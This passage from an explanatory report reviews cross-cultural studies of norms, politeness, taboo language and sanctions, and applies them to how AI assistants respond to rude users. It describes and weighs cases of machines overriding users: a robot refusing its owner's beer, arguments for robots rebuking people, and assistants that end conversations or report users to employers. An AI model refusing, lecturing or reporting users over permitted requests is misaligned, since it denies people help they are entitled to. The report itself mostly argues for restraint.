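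Permissive societies are more relaxed about some kinds of behaviour than others. The researchers also asked some participants what the main problem would be for someone who disapproved of a behaviour, with options including that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. Societies with more individualistic morality were especially lenient on vulgar behaviour and stricter on inconsiderate behaviour. These effects are smaller than the general one. The standardised coefficient is 0.13 for general permissiveness, 0.02 for extra leniency on vulgarity and about −0.05 for strictness on inconsiderateness.

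"Stricter" here is relative to how permissive a society is in general. Eriksson and colleagues advise someone moving to a less individualistic society to expect somewhat stricter norms, especially about vulgar behaviour and less so about inconsiderate behaviour. They don't suggest that inconsiderate behaviour will be accepted there.

The distinction matters for the developer who called ChatGPT a dimwit. The word would be coarse and hurtful if said to a colleague, but when said to a coding assistant it is only coarse, unless a colleague is reading. If people see it this way, swearing at an assistant is mainly a matter of vulgarity, and disapproval should be strongest where morality is less individualistic. But the main argument for pushback is that users may start treating people the same way, and this concern for others carries more weight where morality is more individualistic. So the societies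 that disapprove most of the swearing may not be the ones that find the argument for pushback most convincing. Nobody has tested this, and it depends on whether people think that insulting software hurts no one.

The researchers also measured how far each concern depends on the situation. Vulgarity depends almost entirely on the behaviour itself, with only 9% of the variation depending on the situation, compared with 60% for inconsiderateness and 79% for lacking sense. Laughing out loud, for example, is inconsiderate in a library but would bother few people at a party. An assistant may therefore be able to recognise vulgar behaviour without knowing much about the setting, but it can't tell whether a user is being inconsiderate without knowing who else is affected. Recognising vulgarity doesn't show whether anyone minds it, though, since people can agree that a joke is vulgar and still enjoy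 it.

### How much societies agree

Eriksson and colleagues describe the variation between societies as relatively small. People in different societies tend to consider the same behaviours inappropriate, and norms vary far more between situations than between societies. In Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), Eriksson says the most striking result was how consistent the ratings were, when one might have expected enormous cultural differences. For example, people all over the world think it is wrong to listen to headphones at a funeral but fine to do so while walking down the street.

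People in different societies also agree about why a behaviour is objectionable. The researchers split the societies into a more individualistic half and a less individualistic half, then compared their judgements of the same acts. The correlation between the two halves was 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lacking sense, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers conclude that societies differ in how much weight they give each concern, not in what the behaviours mean.

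This is good evidence against building an assistant with entirely separate rules for every country. A developer who knows only that a user is at a job interview or a funeral can probably judge what behaviour is acceptable better than one who knows only the user's country.

However, the survey probably makes norms look more uniform across societies than they would be for chat messages. It covered situations as different as funerals and parties, which guarantees large differences between situations. People who use a coding assistant are mostly at work, so their setting varies less and their culture may explain a larger share of the remaining differences. The survey also described behaviours in general terms. Two societies can agree that cursing is wrong in a job interview but disagree about which words are curses, and an assistant has to respond to specific words.

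Societies that rank behaviours in the same order can still disagree about which ones are acceptable. Suppose a behaviour has a worldwide average rating of 3.7, just on the appropriate side of the scale's midpoint of 3.5. If it follows the general pattern, the model predicts a rating of about 3.2 in Ethiopia and 4.1 in Sweden. People in both countries would agree that it is worse than singing in the park and better than shouting at a funeral, but Ethiopians would consider it slightly inappropriate and Swedes slightly appropriate. Small cultural differences therefore matter most for borderline behaviour and make no difference to behaviour that nearly everyone condemns or accepts.

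Norms have also changed little over time. For 22 societies, the researchers could compare their ratings of 12 behaviours with ratings another team collected between 2000 and 2003. Arguing became less acceptable. Its average rating fell by 0.31 points, and only three societies rated it higher than before. Cursing showed almost no trend, with its average rating rising by 0.09 points and 13 of the 22 societies rating it more acceptable. Crying changed the most. Its average rating rose by 0.56 points, and it became more acceptable in all 22 societies.

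The researchers were surprised to find that norms against vulgar behaviour as a group had become slightly stricter. They suggest that people may increasingly see vulgarity as a way of offending others, and so as a kind of harm. They give cursing as an example of the trend, although their own figures show it becoming slightly more acceptable. Because they had only two surveys, 20 years apart, they also can't tell whether any of these changes happened gradually or recently.

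The data have other weaknesses. The researchers' collaborators used convenience samples, recruiting people they could easily reach, for example by email or social media. The average participant was 27 years old, and more than half were students. However, students and non-students barely differed in individualistic morality, and the samples' values matched those in representative surveys fairly well. The researchers also didn't establish full measurement invariance for their scale of individualistic morality. Some of the dilemmas seem to work differently in different societies, so two societies with the same score may not have quite the same values. Each society's rating of each combination comes from 54 people on average, but sometimes from only one. None of this seriously undermines the broad pattern, but the data aren't reliable enough for a developer to determine how a particular country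 feels about cursing at work.

### Tight and loose societies

For *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011), Gelfand, Raver and colleagues collected ratings from 6,823 people in 33 nations between 2000 and 2003. They call a culture tight if it has many strong norms and tolerates little deviance, and loose if its norms are weak and it tolerates deviance.

The survey measured tightness by asking people how far they agreed with six statements about their country. One was that "if someone acts in an inappropriate way, others will strongly disapprove". Others concerned how many norms there are, how clear they are and how often people comply. Scores ranged from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan, with the United States at 5.1. Some scores don't fit popular stereotypes. For example, Norway scored as tighter (9.5) than Japan (8.6).

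Tightness partly predicts how tolerant people are. Gelfand and colleagues compared their tightness scores with answers to the World Values Survey, which asks representative samples whether things such as cheating on taxes, taking bribes, divorce, homosexuality and suicide are ever justifiable. People in tighter nations found them less justifiable (a correlation of −0.48), and their answers varied less. Tighter nations also allowed a narrower range of behaviour in everyday places such as banks, parks and restaurants (a correlation of 0.55).

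A correlation of −0.48 means that tightness accounts for about 23% of the variation between nations in how justifiable people find these acts. Some of the acts harm other people, others are private choices, and none is an insult. The result supports the general idea that some societies are stricter about deviance, but it gives little reason to expect that Norwegians would be quicker than Americans to object when someone calls an assistant a dimwit.

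Country scores are also a poor guide to individuals, because nationality explained only 13% of the variation in people's answers to the six statements. Gelfand and colleagues report that people in the same nation largely agreed with each other, but both findings can be true if people in different nations also gave fairly similar answers.

Other researchers doubt that the scale measures one thing, or that it measures tightness at all. *A multi-country, multi-sector replication challenge* (Treviño, Egri and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 18 groups from six countries and did not find the single underlying factor that Gelfand and colleagues had reported. *The nature and utility of cultural tightness–looseness* (2025) argues that people's answers probably reflect unfounded stereotypes about their own nation. For some statements, national averages of how people described their own behaviour were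 unrelated to how people in the same countries described their compatriots. The paper also notes that a society can be tight in one domain and loose in another.

Tightness doesn't always predict how people respond to information about norms. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* (Acierno, Tedaldi and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment with 16,089 people in 42 countries. Some participants read one of three messages about how many other people were concerned about climate change or were doing something about it. If people in tight cultures pay more attention to norms, these messages should have affected them more, but there was no uniform effect of this kind. The experiment was about climate change rather than manners, but the result is a reason not to assume that "people here don't talk like that" will discourage people more in Singapore than in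 the Netherlands.

An assistant shouldn't use a national tightness score to set its thresholds. The differences that Eriksson and colleagues found between vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour suggest that a single score is too crude. A society can tolerate coarse language but not people who disturb their neighbours, and a developer who knew only that the society was classed as loose would miss this distinction, which they need to know.

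### Politeness and the weight of a request

These surveys cover conduct in general, but users mostly communicate with an assistant in words. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out the best-known theory of why some wordings are ruder than others in *Politeness* (1987). They start from face, the public self-image that everyone wants to maintain. People want others to approve of them (positive face) and not to impose on them (negative face). A face-threatening act endangers one of these. A request threatens the hearer's negative face, while an insult threatens their positive face.

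Brown and Levinson propose that the weight of a face-threatening act is

W = D + P + R.

The weight of an act depends on the social distance between speaker and hearer, the hearer's power over the speaker, and how large an imposition the act is in their culture. The greater the weight, the more politeness a speaker needs to soften the act. People can speak bluntly when the weight is low, but as it rises they joke, apologise, hint, or say nothing.

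The request "Give me the right file name now" contains no insult. Suppose each term is scored from 1 to 5. These numbers are invented, since the theory doesn't include any.

| Hearer | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A close teammate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A department head, where correcting a superior is routine | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| A department head, where correcting a superior is a serious matter | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |

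The wording is the same each time. A close teammate would probably not notice it, because a request with a weight of 3 needs no softening. Either department head would find it rude, and the one in the third row would find it ruder. A message's rudeness therefore depends on how far its politeness falls short of what the act requires, and an assistant that looks only at the wording misses how much politeness was required.

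Adding "dimwit" also threatens the hearer's positive face. A close teammate might still take it as a joke, and Brown and Levinson count joking as a way to show closeness. With the department head, the insult makes an already inadequate request much worse.

The theory gives some support for being blunt with assistants. Software has no power over its user, and asking it for a file name is hardly an imposition, so P and R should both be low. The social distance (D) between a person and a program is less clear. But on most assumptions the total is small, and a bare command is not evidence that the user is hostile. This fits Gu and colleagues' advice that assistants should respond neutrally to blunt commands.

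### The Japanese objection

Brown and Levinson claimed that face and the formula were universal, and that culture affected only the values people put into the formula. Two Japanese linguists objected that the theory assumes an individual who mainly wants to be left alone.

Yoshiko Matsumoto, in *Reexamination of the Universality of Face* (1988), argued that people in Japan are more concerned with acknowledging their place in relation to others. For example, Japanese speakers commonly say *yoroshiku onegaishimasu* when they meet someone, which roughly asks the other person to treat them well. Taken literally, this request imposes on someone they have only just met, but it is polite because it acknowledges that the speaker depends on the hearer.

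She also pointed out that a Japanese speaker can't even say "today is Saturday" without choosing a verb form that shows how formal they are being with the hearer. The sentence doesn't request anything or insult anyone, so it contains no face-threatening act to soften in Brown and Levinson's terms, yet a speaker who picks the wrong form will still seem rude.

In *Formal Forms and Discernment* (1989), Sachiko Ide distinguished politeness that speakers choose as a strategy from politeness that the situation requires, which is called *wakimae* in Japanese and which she translated as "discernment". A student talking about a professor in Japanese is expected to use an honorific verb, much as an English speaker is expected to match a verb to its subject. The student uses the honorific because of their relationship, not as a calculated way to protect the professor's feelings, so leaving it out gets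 the relationship wrong.

Atsushi Fukada and Noriko Asato answered this objection in 2004, arguing that the original formula can handle honorifics. They said that when the hearer has much higher status, D and P are already so large that even a harmless remark carries weight and needs polite forms. Their argument may save the formula, but it implies that in Japanese a speaker can be rude without making a demand or using an offensive word.

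Whichever side of this debate is right, an assistant will have difficulty recognizing rudeness in Japanese. A system that looks for insults and commands will miss some of it. A system trained to notice missing honorifics instead will need a standard for which forms users should use with software, and the theories offer little guidance on that. A user who drops polite forms might be showing contempt, or might be typing as people do into a search box.

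### What people find impolite

For *Cross-cultural Variation in the Perception of Impoliteness* (2010), Jonathan Culpeper and colleagues collected accounts from students in England, China, Finland, Germany and Turkey of occasions when someone had said something that made them feel bad. The researchers analysed 500 of these events.

They sorted the events by what the offender had violated, using a scheme by the linguist Helen Spencer-Oatey. Most cases fell into three of its five categories. Some attacked quality face, a person's wish to be valued for qualities such as intelligence or appearance. Others violated equity rights, the expectation that people will treat us fairly and not order us around or exploit us. Still others violated association rights, the expectation that people will include us and show us a suitable amount of concern.

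Attacks on quality face were the most prominent offences in the English reports, while violations of equity rights were the most prominent in the Chinese ones. Calling someone a dimwit attacks quality face, so it resembles the typical offence in the English data. Repeatedly ordering someone to redo their work without thanking them is closer to the typical offence in the Chinese data, although it may contain no insult.

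This doesn't mean that Chinese students mind insults less, because the number of reported offences of each kind depends on how often they happen as well as how much they hurt. English students may insult each other more, or Chinese students may be treated unfairly more often. Students are also a narrow group in every country. But the study shows a weakness in judging an assistant's cultural sensitivity only by how it responds to translated insults, as if insults were the standard form of rudeness everywhere.

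### Insult and honour

People can agree that a remark is an insult and still react very differently. Dov Cohen, Richard Nisbett and colleagues showed this within one country and language in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996). They ran three experiments with white male students at the University of Michigan, some from the northern United States and others from the South. Nisbett and Cohen had argued that the South has a culture of honour, in which a man who lets an insult pass loses standing.

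In each experiment, an accomplice of the researchers bumped into some of the students in a corridor and called each one an "asshole". In the first experiment, observers found that the northerners tended to look more amused than angry, while the southerners tended to look angrier.

The second experiment measured cortisol, a hormone that rises with stress. It rose by 79% in insulted southerners, compared with 42% in southerners who weren't insulted. In northerners it rose by 33% with the insult and 39% without it, so the insult seems to have made no difference.

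In the third experiment, a large man then walked towards the student down a corridor too narrow for both of them. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside when he was about nine feet away, earlier than the northerners did, but those who had just been insulted waited until he was about three feet away. The insult barely changed when the northerners stepped aside.

The accomplice bumped into northerners and southerners and insulted them with the same familiar word, but the groups differed in how much the insult mattered to them. In the decision rule, this is a difference in C2, how bad it is to let a violation pass, so improving an assistant's grasp of local slang would not capture it. The southerners were also more courteous than the northerners until they were insulted, so a developer who saw only their everyday manners might badly misjudge how they would react to a serious provocation.

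The participants were young men at a single university in the 1990s, and southerners who choose to study in Michigan may not be typical. They were also the targets of insults, unlike a user who swears at an assistant, so the experiments show how people react to being insulted but not how they judge someone who insults a machine. The experiments may be more informative about how users react to pushback, although how societies judge reprimands is a separate matter from how they judge insults. Someone who has learned that he must answer every slight could take a reprimand from an assistant as a slight, particularly if others can see it.

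### Taboo words

An assistant would need to know which words are swear words in a society, as well as how seriously people there take swearing. *Taboo language across the globe* (Sulpizio, Günther and colleagues, 2024) presents a database of taboo words from 17 countries, covering 13 languages and every permanently inhabited continent. In the first study, 1,046 people provided the words. In the second, people rated the words on six dimensions, with 455 participants for each dimension.

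In every language, people found taboo words extremely unpleasant and emotionally intense, and the words were very rare in writing. Another similarity between societies is that all of them seem to have a set of words that provoke a strong reaction.

But Sulpizio and colleagues also found substantial differences between countries in how taboo and how offensive the words were. They conclude that understanding taboo language requires knowing the particular community. A developer therefore can't translate a list of English swear words into another language and expect the translations to be equally offensive, and a single list may not work for every country that shares a language. Anyone who trains or tests an AI system on people's ratings of offensive text has the same problem, because the ratings depend on who gave them.

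The rarity of taboo words in writing also makes it harder for an AI system to learn how strong they are. People mostly learn this by hearing others use the words and seeing how listeners react. Written text records less of this, and probably least about mild or friendly uses among people who know each other well. A system trained mainly on text may learn that a word is offensive without learning that people in some workplaces routinely call each other by it.

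## How the accepted response to a violation differs between societies

People in two offices can agree that it is wrong to call a colleague a dimwit but disagree about how to respond. In one office, they expect the insulted colleague to object on the spot. In the other, they expect everyone to say nothing and would think a colleague who objected was causing a scene. Researchers call these expectations metanorms, meaning norms about how people may respond to someone who has broken a norm.

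An assistant could correctly judge how insulting the word is in both offices and still respond wrongly in one of them. In the decision rule, metanorms mainly affect the harm of mistaken pushback (C1) and of justified pushback (K), and the effect can differ by type of response. For example, a group may resent an open objection more than a cooler tone, or the reverse.

### What people in 57 countries consider fitting

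For *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) surveyed 22,863 people, most of them students. One of the survey's ten scenarios was an animation in which someone takes all that is left of a shared resource. Four described behaviour that was out of place: listening to headphones at a funeral, sleeping in a restaurant, singing in a library and reading a newspaper at the cinema. The other five described someone reacting, perhaps too harshly, to another person's behaviour, such as a man who uses physical force against someone who has insulted his mother.

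Participants rated the behaviour in each scenario, and four possible responses to it, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 5 (extremely appropriate). The responses were making an angry remark, talking to someone else about the person (gossip), deliberately avoiding the person in future, and doing nothing.

In almost every country, the worse people thought an act was, the more appropriate they found the sanctions. The average correlation between the rating of the act and the rating of the response was −0.77 for angry remarks, −0.67 for gossip and −0.39 for avoidance. For doing nothing it was 0.57, so people found inaction more appropriate when the act was less serious. This supports Lange and colleagues' view that a more serious violation permits a stronger response, but it doesn't establish which response an assistant should choose.

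To compare countries on that, Eriksson and colleagues had to separate people's views of the response from their views of the act. Otherwise a country that was merely more shocked by singing in libraries would seem keener on rebukes. They used the five scenarios that don't involve a reaction and fitted the model

R = M + b₁N₁ + b₂N₂ + error.

R is one person's rating of a response. N₁ is how acceptable people in that person's country find the act on average, and N₂ is how acceptable the person finds it. M is the country's metanorm for the response, meaning how appropriate people there would find the response if the act were equally bad everywhere.

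Averaged over all countries, the mean rating was 2.67 for doing nothing, 2.61 for an angry remark, 2.40 for gossip and 2.02 for avoidance. The midpoint of the scale is 2.5, so people were lukewarm about even the most popular responses. An angry remark was rated highest in 26 countries and doing nothing in the other 31. In 17 of those 31, gossip was the most acceptable sanction. Thailand was the only country where avoidance was the most acceptable sanction.

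The differences between countries are real but fairly small. The confidence intervals around the averages imply that a country's score for angry remarks is typically about 0.2 points from the worldwide average. Doing nothing and making an angry remark have such close average scores that small differences can change which ranks first. The gap between an angry remark and avoidance is about three times as large, which helps explain why avoidance so rarely ranked first.

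### Why strictness is not a single scale

The data don't support the idea that some societies simply favour sanctions more than others, which would have let developers give an assistant a single setting for strictness. Countries that were more accepting of physical confrontation were also more accepting of avoidance (a correlation of 0.56) but less accepting of gossip (−0.72). Countries more accepting of gossip were also less accepting of avoidance (−0.57) and angry remarks (−0.50), while approval of angry remarks was only weakly correlated with approval of physical confrontation (0.14). The negative correlations are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers adjusted the ratings to give everyone the same overall average, so a person who rated one item higher had to rate others lower.

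How acceptable people find each response is also related to different features of their society. This table gives the correlations for several features of a country.

| Feature of the country | Angry remark | Avoidance | Gossip | Doing nothing | Physical confrontation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | −0.36 | −0.37 | 0.58 | 0.45 | −0.67 |
| Individualism | −0.37 | −0.37 | 0.43 | 0.48 | −0.61 |
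| Gender equality | −0.11 | −0.58 | 0.49 | 0.29 | −0.72 |
| Acceptance of unequal power | 0.34 | 0.36 | −0.43 | −0.51 | 0.69 |
| Tightness | −0.05 | 0.37 | −0.16 | −0.30 | 0.50 |

People in richer and more individualistic countries tend to be more comfortable with gossip and inaction and less comfortable with the other responses. Wealth, individualism and equality tend to occur together, so the table can't show which of them matters. The last row shows that people in tight societies are more approving of avoidance than people in loose ones but no more approving of an angry remark, which is a further reason not to set thresholds by national tightness.

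In *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation*, Eriksson, Simpson and Vartanova (2021) compared societies by the share of people who consider tolerance and respect for others an especially important quality for children to learn. This share predicted how cooperative people were in an economic game, how strongly they disapproved of someone who took a shared resource, and how far they preferred gossip to physical confrontation. An emphasis on unselfishness predicted these less well. The analysis is correlational, but it suggests that a society that values tolerance can still disapprove of selfish behaviour, but accept different responses to it than other societies do.

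A country's metanorms seem fairly consistent across different kinds of violation. Scores from the shared-resource scenario alone correlated at 0.92 with the full scores for gossip, 0.79 for angry remarks and 0.66 for avoidance, though some of this agreement arises because the full scores include that scenario. People also report using a response more in countries where it is considered more appropriate, with correlations from 0.40 for angry remarks to 0.60 for gossip.

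The participants, about 200 in each country, were mostly students in cities, and they judged minor offences that somebody else had witnessed. This evidence is too limited to justify building a special mode for Thailand, but it gives better support to the claim that the ranking of responses isn't the same everywhere.

### How human sanctions correspond to pushback

Of the survey's four responses, an angry remark is the closest to discouraging, since both let the offender know that somebody objects. But nobody proposes that an assistant should respond angrily, and people who dislike angry remarks may be happy with calm ones. The survey did not include a calm correction.

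Avoidance resembles both distancing and disengaging. Doing nothing corresponds to continuing to help in the usual friendly way. Physical confrontation has no counterpart in a chat.

The only AI response that corresponds to gossip is reporting the user to someone else, such as the operator, the developer or an employer. People in rich, individualistic countries approve of gossip, but this does not show that they would welcome such reports. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that gossip lets people check whether others share their judgement, and that in individualistic societies the listener is less likely to be close to the person under discussion. A report to the user's boss differs because the boss can punish the user.

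The comparison also assumes that the assistant is entitled to respond as a person would. Someone who objects to headphones at a funeral is usually a fellow mourner, whereas an assistant is a product that the user or their employer has chosen to use. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews mixed findings on whether people obey robots. It reports that Jois and Wagner found people less likely to comply with punishments from a robot, and that people may not accept a robot's authority to punish. Two other studies it reviews had opposite results on whether people comply more with a robot that seems to have authority.

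Reactions to AI pushback are hard to predict in countries that accept unequal power. People there approve more of confrontation on average, but the survey didn't specify who was confronting whom. If they see the assistant as a subordinate, they might find a rebuke from it especially out of place.

### Whether distancing is a mild first step

Lange and colleagues list distancing among the gentle measures an assistant should try first. Yet people rated avoidance an average of 0.59 points less appropriate than an angry remark. Avoidance was the least acceptable of the four responses, and approval of it correlated with approval of physical confrontation. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may see both as punishment, but not gossip.

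These ratings count more heavily against some forms of pushback than others. Participants rated a decision to avoid somebody in future, which is most like ending the conversation, or remembering an insult and holding it against the user a week later. A reply that drops the jokes but still fixes the zip file is much milder. The ratings therefore give little reason to worry about a neutral tone, though they do cast doubt on the idea that withdrawing support is gentler than saying what is wrong.

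A Dutch diary study supports the same conclusion. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) surveyed 257 people every evening for two weeks about behaviour they had suffered, witnessed or heard about that day and thought was wrong. Participants, who could give more than one response, said they had gossiped about the offender in 44% of cases, confronted them in 35% and avoided them in 35%.

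The more wrong these people thought the behaviour was, the more likely they were to avoid the offender or gossip, and the less likely they were to confront the offender, so avoidance was not a mild first step before confrontation. They also tended to confront people whose welfare they valued and to avoid people they valued less. A user may therefore take an assistant's coldness as a sign that it has given up on them, whereas an objection at least implies that they could do better.

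Molho and colleagues explain much of the pattern by the risk of retaliation. Confronting someone who has done something terrible could be dangerous, and participants were less likely to confront offenders who had more power than they did. An AI assistant faces little risk of retaliation from an angry user, so one of the main reasons people avoid offenders rather than confront them doesn't apply to it.

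The diary findings can be consistent with the 57-country survey, where people found confrontation more appropriate for worse acts, because people can approve of confronting someone but not dare to do it. Rebukes may therefore be rare even where everyone would be glad if somebody else delivered them. The diaries also included serious wrongs, while the survey was mostly about things like singing in a library.

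### How often people do nothing

The most common response to a minor offence may be to do nothing. Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, gave 314 adults in Quebec short descriptions of violations, such as someone swearing at their children's daycare, and asked what they would do. Participants chose to do nothing 73% of the time, to talk negatively about the person 12%, to make a derogatory remark 10% and to avoid the person in future 5%. They chose inaction less often when the behaviour was worse. Désilets and colleagues note that people in Canada and the United States also generally preferred inaction to punishment in the 57-country survey.

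The 73% figure probably overstates how much people were willing to tolerate, because the only alternatives were punishments. Someone who would have politely asked the parent to stop swearing had no way to say so. More than 90% of the participants were women, and most were highly educated. Still, an assistant that objected to every rude message would be much more critical than these participants said they would be towards a stranger.

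The experiment also tested whether metanorms can change. After their first answers, participants saw how 22 other people had responded to new scenarios. The researchers had selected these answers so that about two-thirds showed the same kind of punishment. Participants then responded to the original scenarios again. Among those who had seen mostly gossip, the estimated probability of choosing gossip for a typical violation rose from 2.6% to 6.0%. The increases were smaller for avoidance (1.2% to 2.7%) and derogatory remarks (1.0% to 1.6%). Overall, participants didn't judge the violations to be any worse than before.

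People's views about how to respond to an act can therefore shift without a matching change in their views about the act itself. If the same thing happens when people watch software, an assistant used by millions could alter the metanorms it is meant to follow. For example, users who often see an assistant end conversations over an insult might come to regard that as a normal reaction. This is only a possibility, because the experiment measured changes over a few minutes in what people said they would do.

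### Anger and disgust

People's emotions also affect which sanctions they approve of. *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures* (Andersson, Vartanova et al., 2024) analysed further data from the 57-country study, covering 17,774 participants in 56 countries. Participants read about a violation and then ticked which of nine emotions they felt.

People who felt angry or disgusted approved more of confrontation and avoidance, and slightly more of gossip. Anger predicted approval of confrontation better than disgust did in 54 of the 56 countries. For avoidance, disgust was the better predictor in 32 countries and anger in 24.

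Users and onlookers will judge an assistant's response partly by how they feel about the violation. If nobody is angry that a developer called ChatGPT a dimwit, a rebuke is likely to seem excessive, even to people who agree that the word was rude.

Emotions explained more of people's judgements in countries that value individual autonomy, such as those where people care less about teaching children obedience and religious faith (correlation 0.63). Andersson and colleagues suggest that people elsewhere rely more on tradition and religion to decide what is appropriate. If so, an assistant could learn more about which responses are acceptable from shared rules in some societies and from the reactions of the people present in others. The result shows that feelings account for more of the disagreement among people in high-autonomy countries, not that those people disagree more.

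### Robots that refuse tactfully

Researchers in human-robot interaction have studied how people react when a machine objects. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argue that a robot's refusal should threaten the user's face, or public self-image, in proportion to how wrong the request is. A harsh refusal of a trivial request is rude. They also think an overly polite refusal of a seriously wrong request may imply that the robot half approves.

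One study showed 58 people in the United States videos of a robot teaching two students the game Battleship. When one student leaves the room, the other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot responds with a question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"), with matching versions for the hint. Every participant saw all four combinations of request and response.

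Participants rated the robot's harshness, directness and politeness on scales from "not enough" to "too much". For all three, the best statistical model included an effect of the request and an effect of the reply. We would expect this if people want the reply to match the request, because a rebuke should then seem closer to "too much" after the request for a hint than after the request about the wallet.

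Jackson and colleagues report that miscalibrated replies made the robot less likeable, but the evidence for this is weaker. If likeability depends on how well the reply matches the request, the combination of the two should matter beyond their separate effects. Compared with a model with no effects, the data were about 10 times as likely under a model with separate effects of request and reply, 9 times as likely under a model with the reply alone, and 7 times as likely under a model with both separate effects and their combination. This comparison provides little support for matching, but it isn't strong evidence against it.

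Everyone in the experiment was in the United States. The 57-country survey suggests that people elsewhere would also accept a stronger response to the wallet request than to the hint, but not that they would switch from a question to a rebuke at the same point. The experiment on abusive users in English and Chinese can't show where that point is, because it recorded how models respond and not which responses speakers of each language find fitting. To find out, researchers would need to ask people in several countries to rate the same assistant replies, including a calm correction, a cooler reply and a refusal.

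A robot can weaken a norm by failing to object. In earlier experiments by the same group, someone told a robot in a room with two computers to destroy the computer, and the robot asked which one. Afterwards, participants were more inclined to think destroying it was permissible. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) tested a way to avoid this, in which the robot addresses whether the act is acceptable before asking for details. Participants found this reply more appropriate, and it did not weaken the norm as the earlier replies had. By the same reasoning, if a user asks for help cheating and an assistant asks which exam it is, the question alone makes cheating seem a little more normal.

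A refusal also doesn't have to be final. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) proposes letting users override a machine's objection. In one of its examples, a robot won't fetch a beer because its owner is an alcoholic. With an override, the refusal becomes discouragement, since the owner hears the objection and then decides. That could make pushback more acceptable to people who resent a machine making the final decision, though an assistant shouldn't offer an override when it refuses to help with an acid attack.

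### A Confucian case for rebukes

In *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) use Confucian ethics to argue that a robot should be willing to rebuke and blame people for unethical requests, even when this is impolite. A developer might assume nearly the opposite, that assistants should avoid open rebukes in East Asia because people there value harmony.

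Zhu and colleagues start from the Confucian idea that a person's duties depend on their roles, such as parent, minister or friend. Friends have a duty to help each other become better people, so a good friend remonstrates with someone who is doing wrong. Flattering them to keep the peace would deprive them of a chance to improve. They argue that a robot that works closely with people as a teammate has a similar role and should help them reflect on the kind of people they are becoming.

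Zhu and colleagues are right that respect for harmony doesn't imply a ban on criticism. But their argument draws mainly on thinkers who lived more than 2,000 years ago, so it can't show what people in China or Korea would accept from an assistant today. It also depends on the assistant's role as a friend or teammate. By the same reasoning, a coding tool might not be entitled to object to the language of someone who opened it five minutes ago.

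Their own review of persuasion research gives a further reason for restraint. It cites a study by Kronrod and colleagues in which blunt demands worked better on people who already agreed that an issue was important, while polite language worked better on those who didn't yet agree. Someone who swears at an assistant probably thinks the swearing doesn't matter, so a rebuke that blames them seems a poor way to persuade them.

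Whether people see shame as useful may also matter. Elder (2023), in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, observes that English-speaking philosophers and psychologists mostly presume shame to be destructive, while Confucian philosophy and many East Asian communities associate it with moral development. Two users could feel equally ashamed after the same rebuke, but one might see the shame as harm the assistant had done and the other as the purpose of the rebuke. The shame adds to K for the first user, even if the rebuke was deserved, while for the second it is one of the benefits lost if the assistant lets the insult pass.

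## How role, relationship and setting change what is acceptable

Norms also differ within one society, depending on who is talking to whom and why. Suppose five users who grew up in the same town, speak the same language and agree about manners each type "You are useless, do it again" to an AI system. If the systems should respond differently, the reason must be the context, since the words and the culture are the same.

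### One sentence in five roles

A pupil sends the sentence to an AI tutor after a confusing explanation of fractions. Most parents would want a human tutor to say something about it, though a good tutor would first find out whether the pupil was upset about the maths. A mild correction suits the tutor's role, but ending the lesson would not, because the pupil still can't do fractions.

If a bank's AI agent has failed three times to unblock a customer's card, "Do it again" is a reasonable demand. An agent that comments on the customer's tone before fixing the card makes bad service worse.

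A user of a companion app might send a harsh message after the companion forgets their mother's name. A human friend would be hurt and might say so. But people often turn to companion apps because they are lonely, so a cold reply could do more harm there than in other settings.

If a programmer sends the message to a coding tool that has broken the same test twice, that is close to swearing at a printer, and the tool should probably just fix the test.

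The fifth user is writing a story with the system and plays a cruel wizard who bullies his apprentice. The sentence is no evidence of hostility, and an objection would spoil the story the user asked for.

The system's role determines which responses are appropriate for it to give, since correcting manners is part of a tutor's job but not a printer's. The relationship covers authority, closeness and payment. The purpose of the exchange distinguishes the wizard from the customer. In the decision rule, purpose mostly changes p, the probability of a violation, while role and relationship mostly change how much harm each mistake does.

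An audience can make both missed and mistaken pushback more harmful. If the class can see the tutor's screen, other pupils see the insult go unanswered, but they also see any correction. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, describe people who felt that self-checkout machines had publicly shamed them for scanning an item badly, even though they knew that neither the machine nor its designer necessarily meant any offence. The paper also suggests that a judgemental remark is more likely to upset someone when it comes from a system acting as their friend or therapist, so mistaken pushback may do most harm on a companion app.

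History matters because people make allowances for those they know. Earp and colleagues describe "idiosyncrasy credits", the tolerance that people earn from each other through loyalty, and suggest that users may expect the same benefit of the doubt from an AI system and be disappointed. A long history also changes the system if it has a memory. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, point out that a personalised chatbot is meaningfully different by a user's five-hundredth exchange than it was at the tenth, partly because of how the user has behaved. If a companion has learned from a user to trade insults, and the two have done so for months, it has little reason to object when that user calls it "useless".

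### What the relationship is for

These judgements about the five roles are intuitive, and a developer would want a way to extend them to new ones. Earp and colleagues offer a model that traces the norms of a relationship to the problems it helps people solve. They distinguish four functions:

- care, which means meeting the other person's needs without expecting a specific return;
- transaction, which means exchanging benefits fairly and keeping track of who owes what;
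- hierarchy, which means coordinating people who have unequal authority over each other;
- mating, which covers sexual and romantic partnership.

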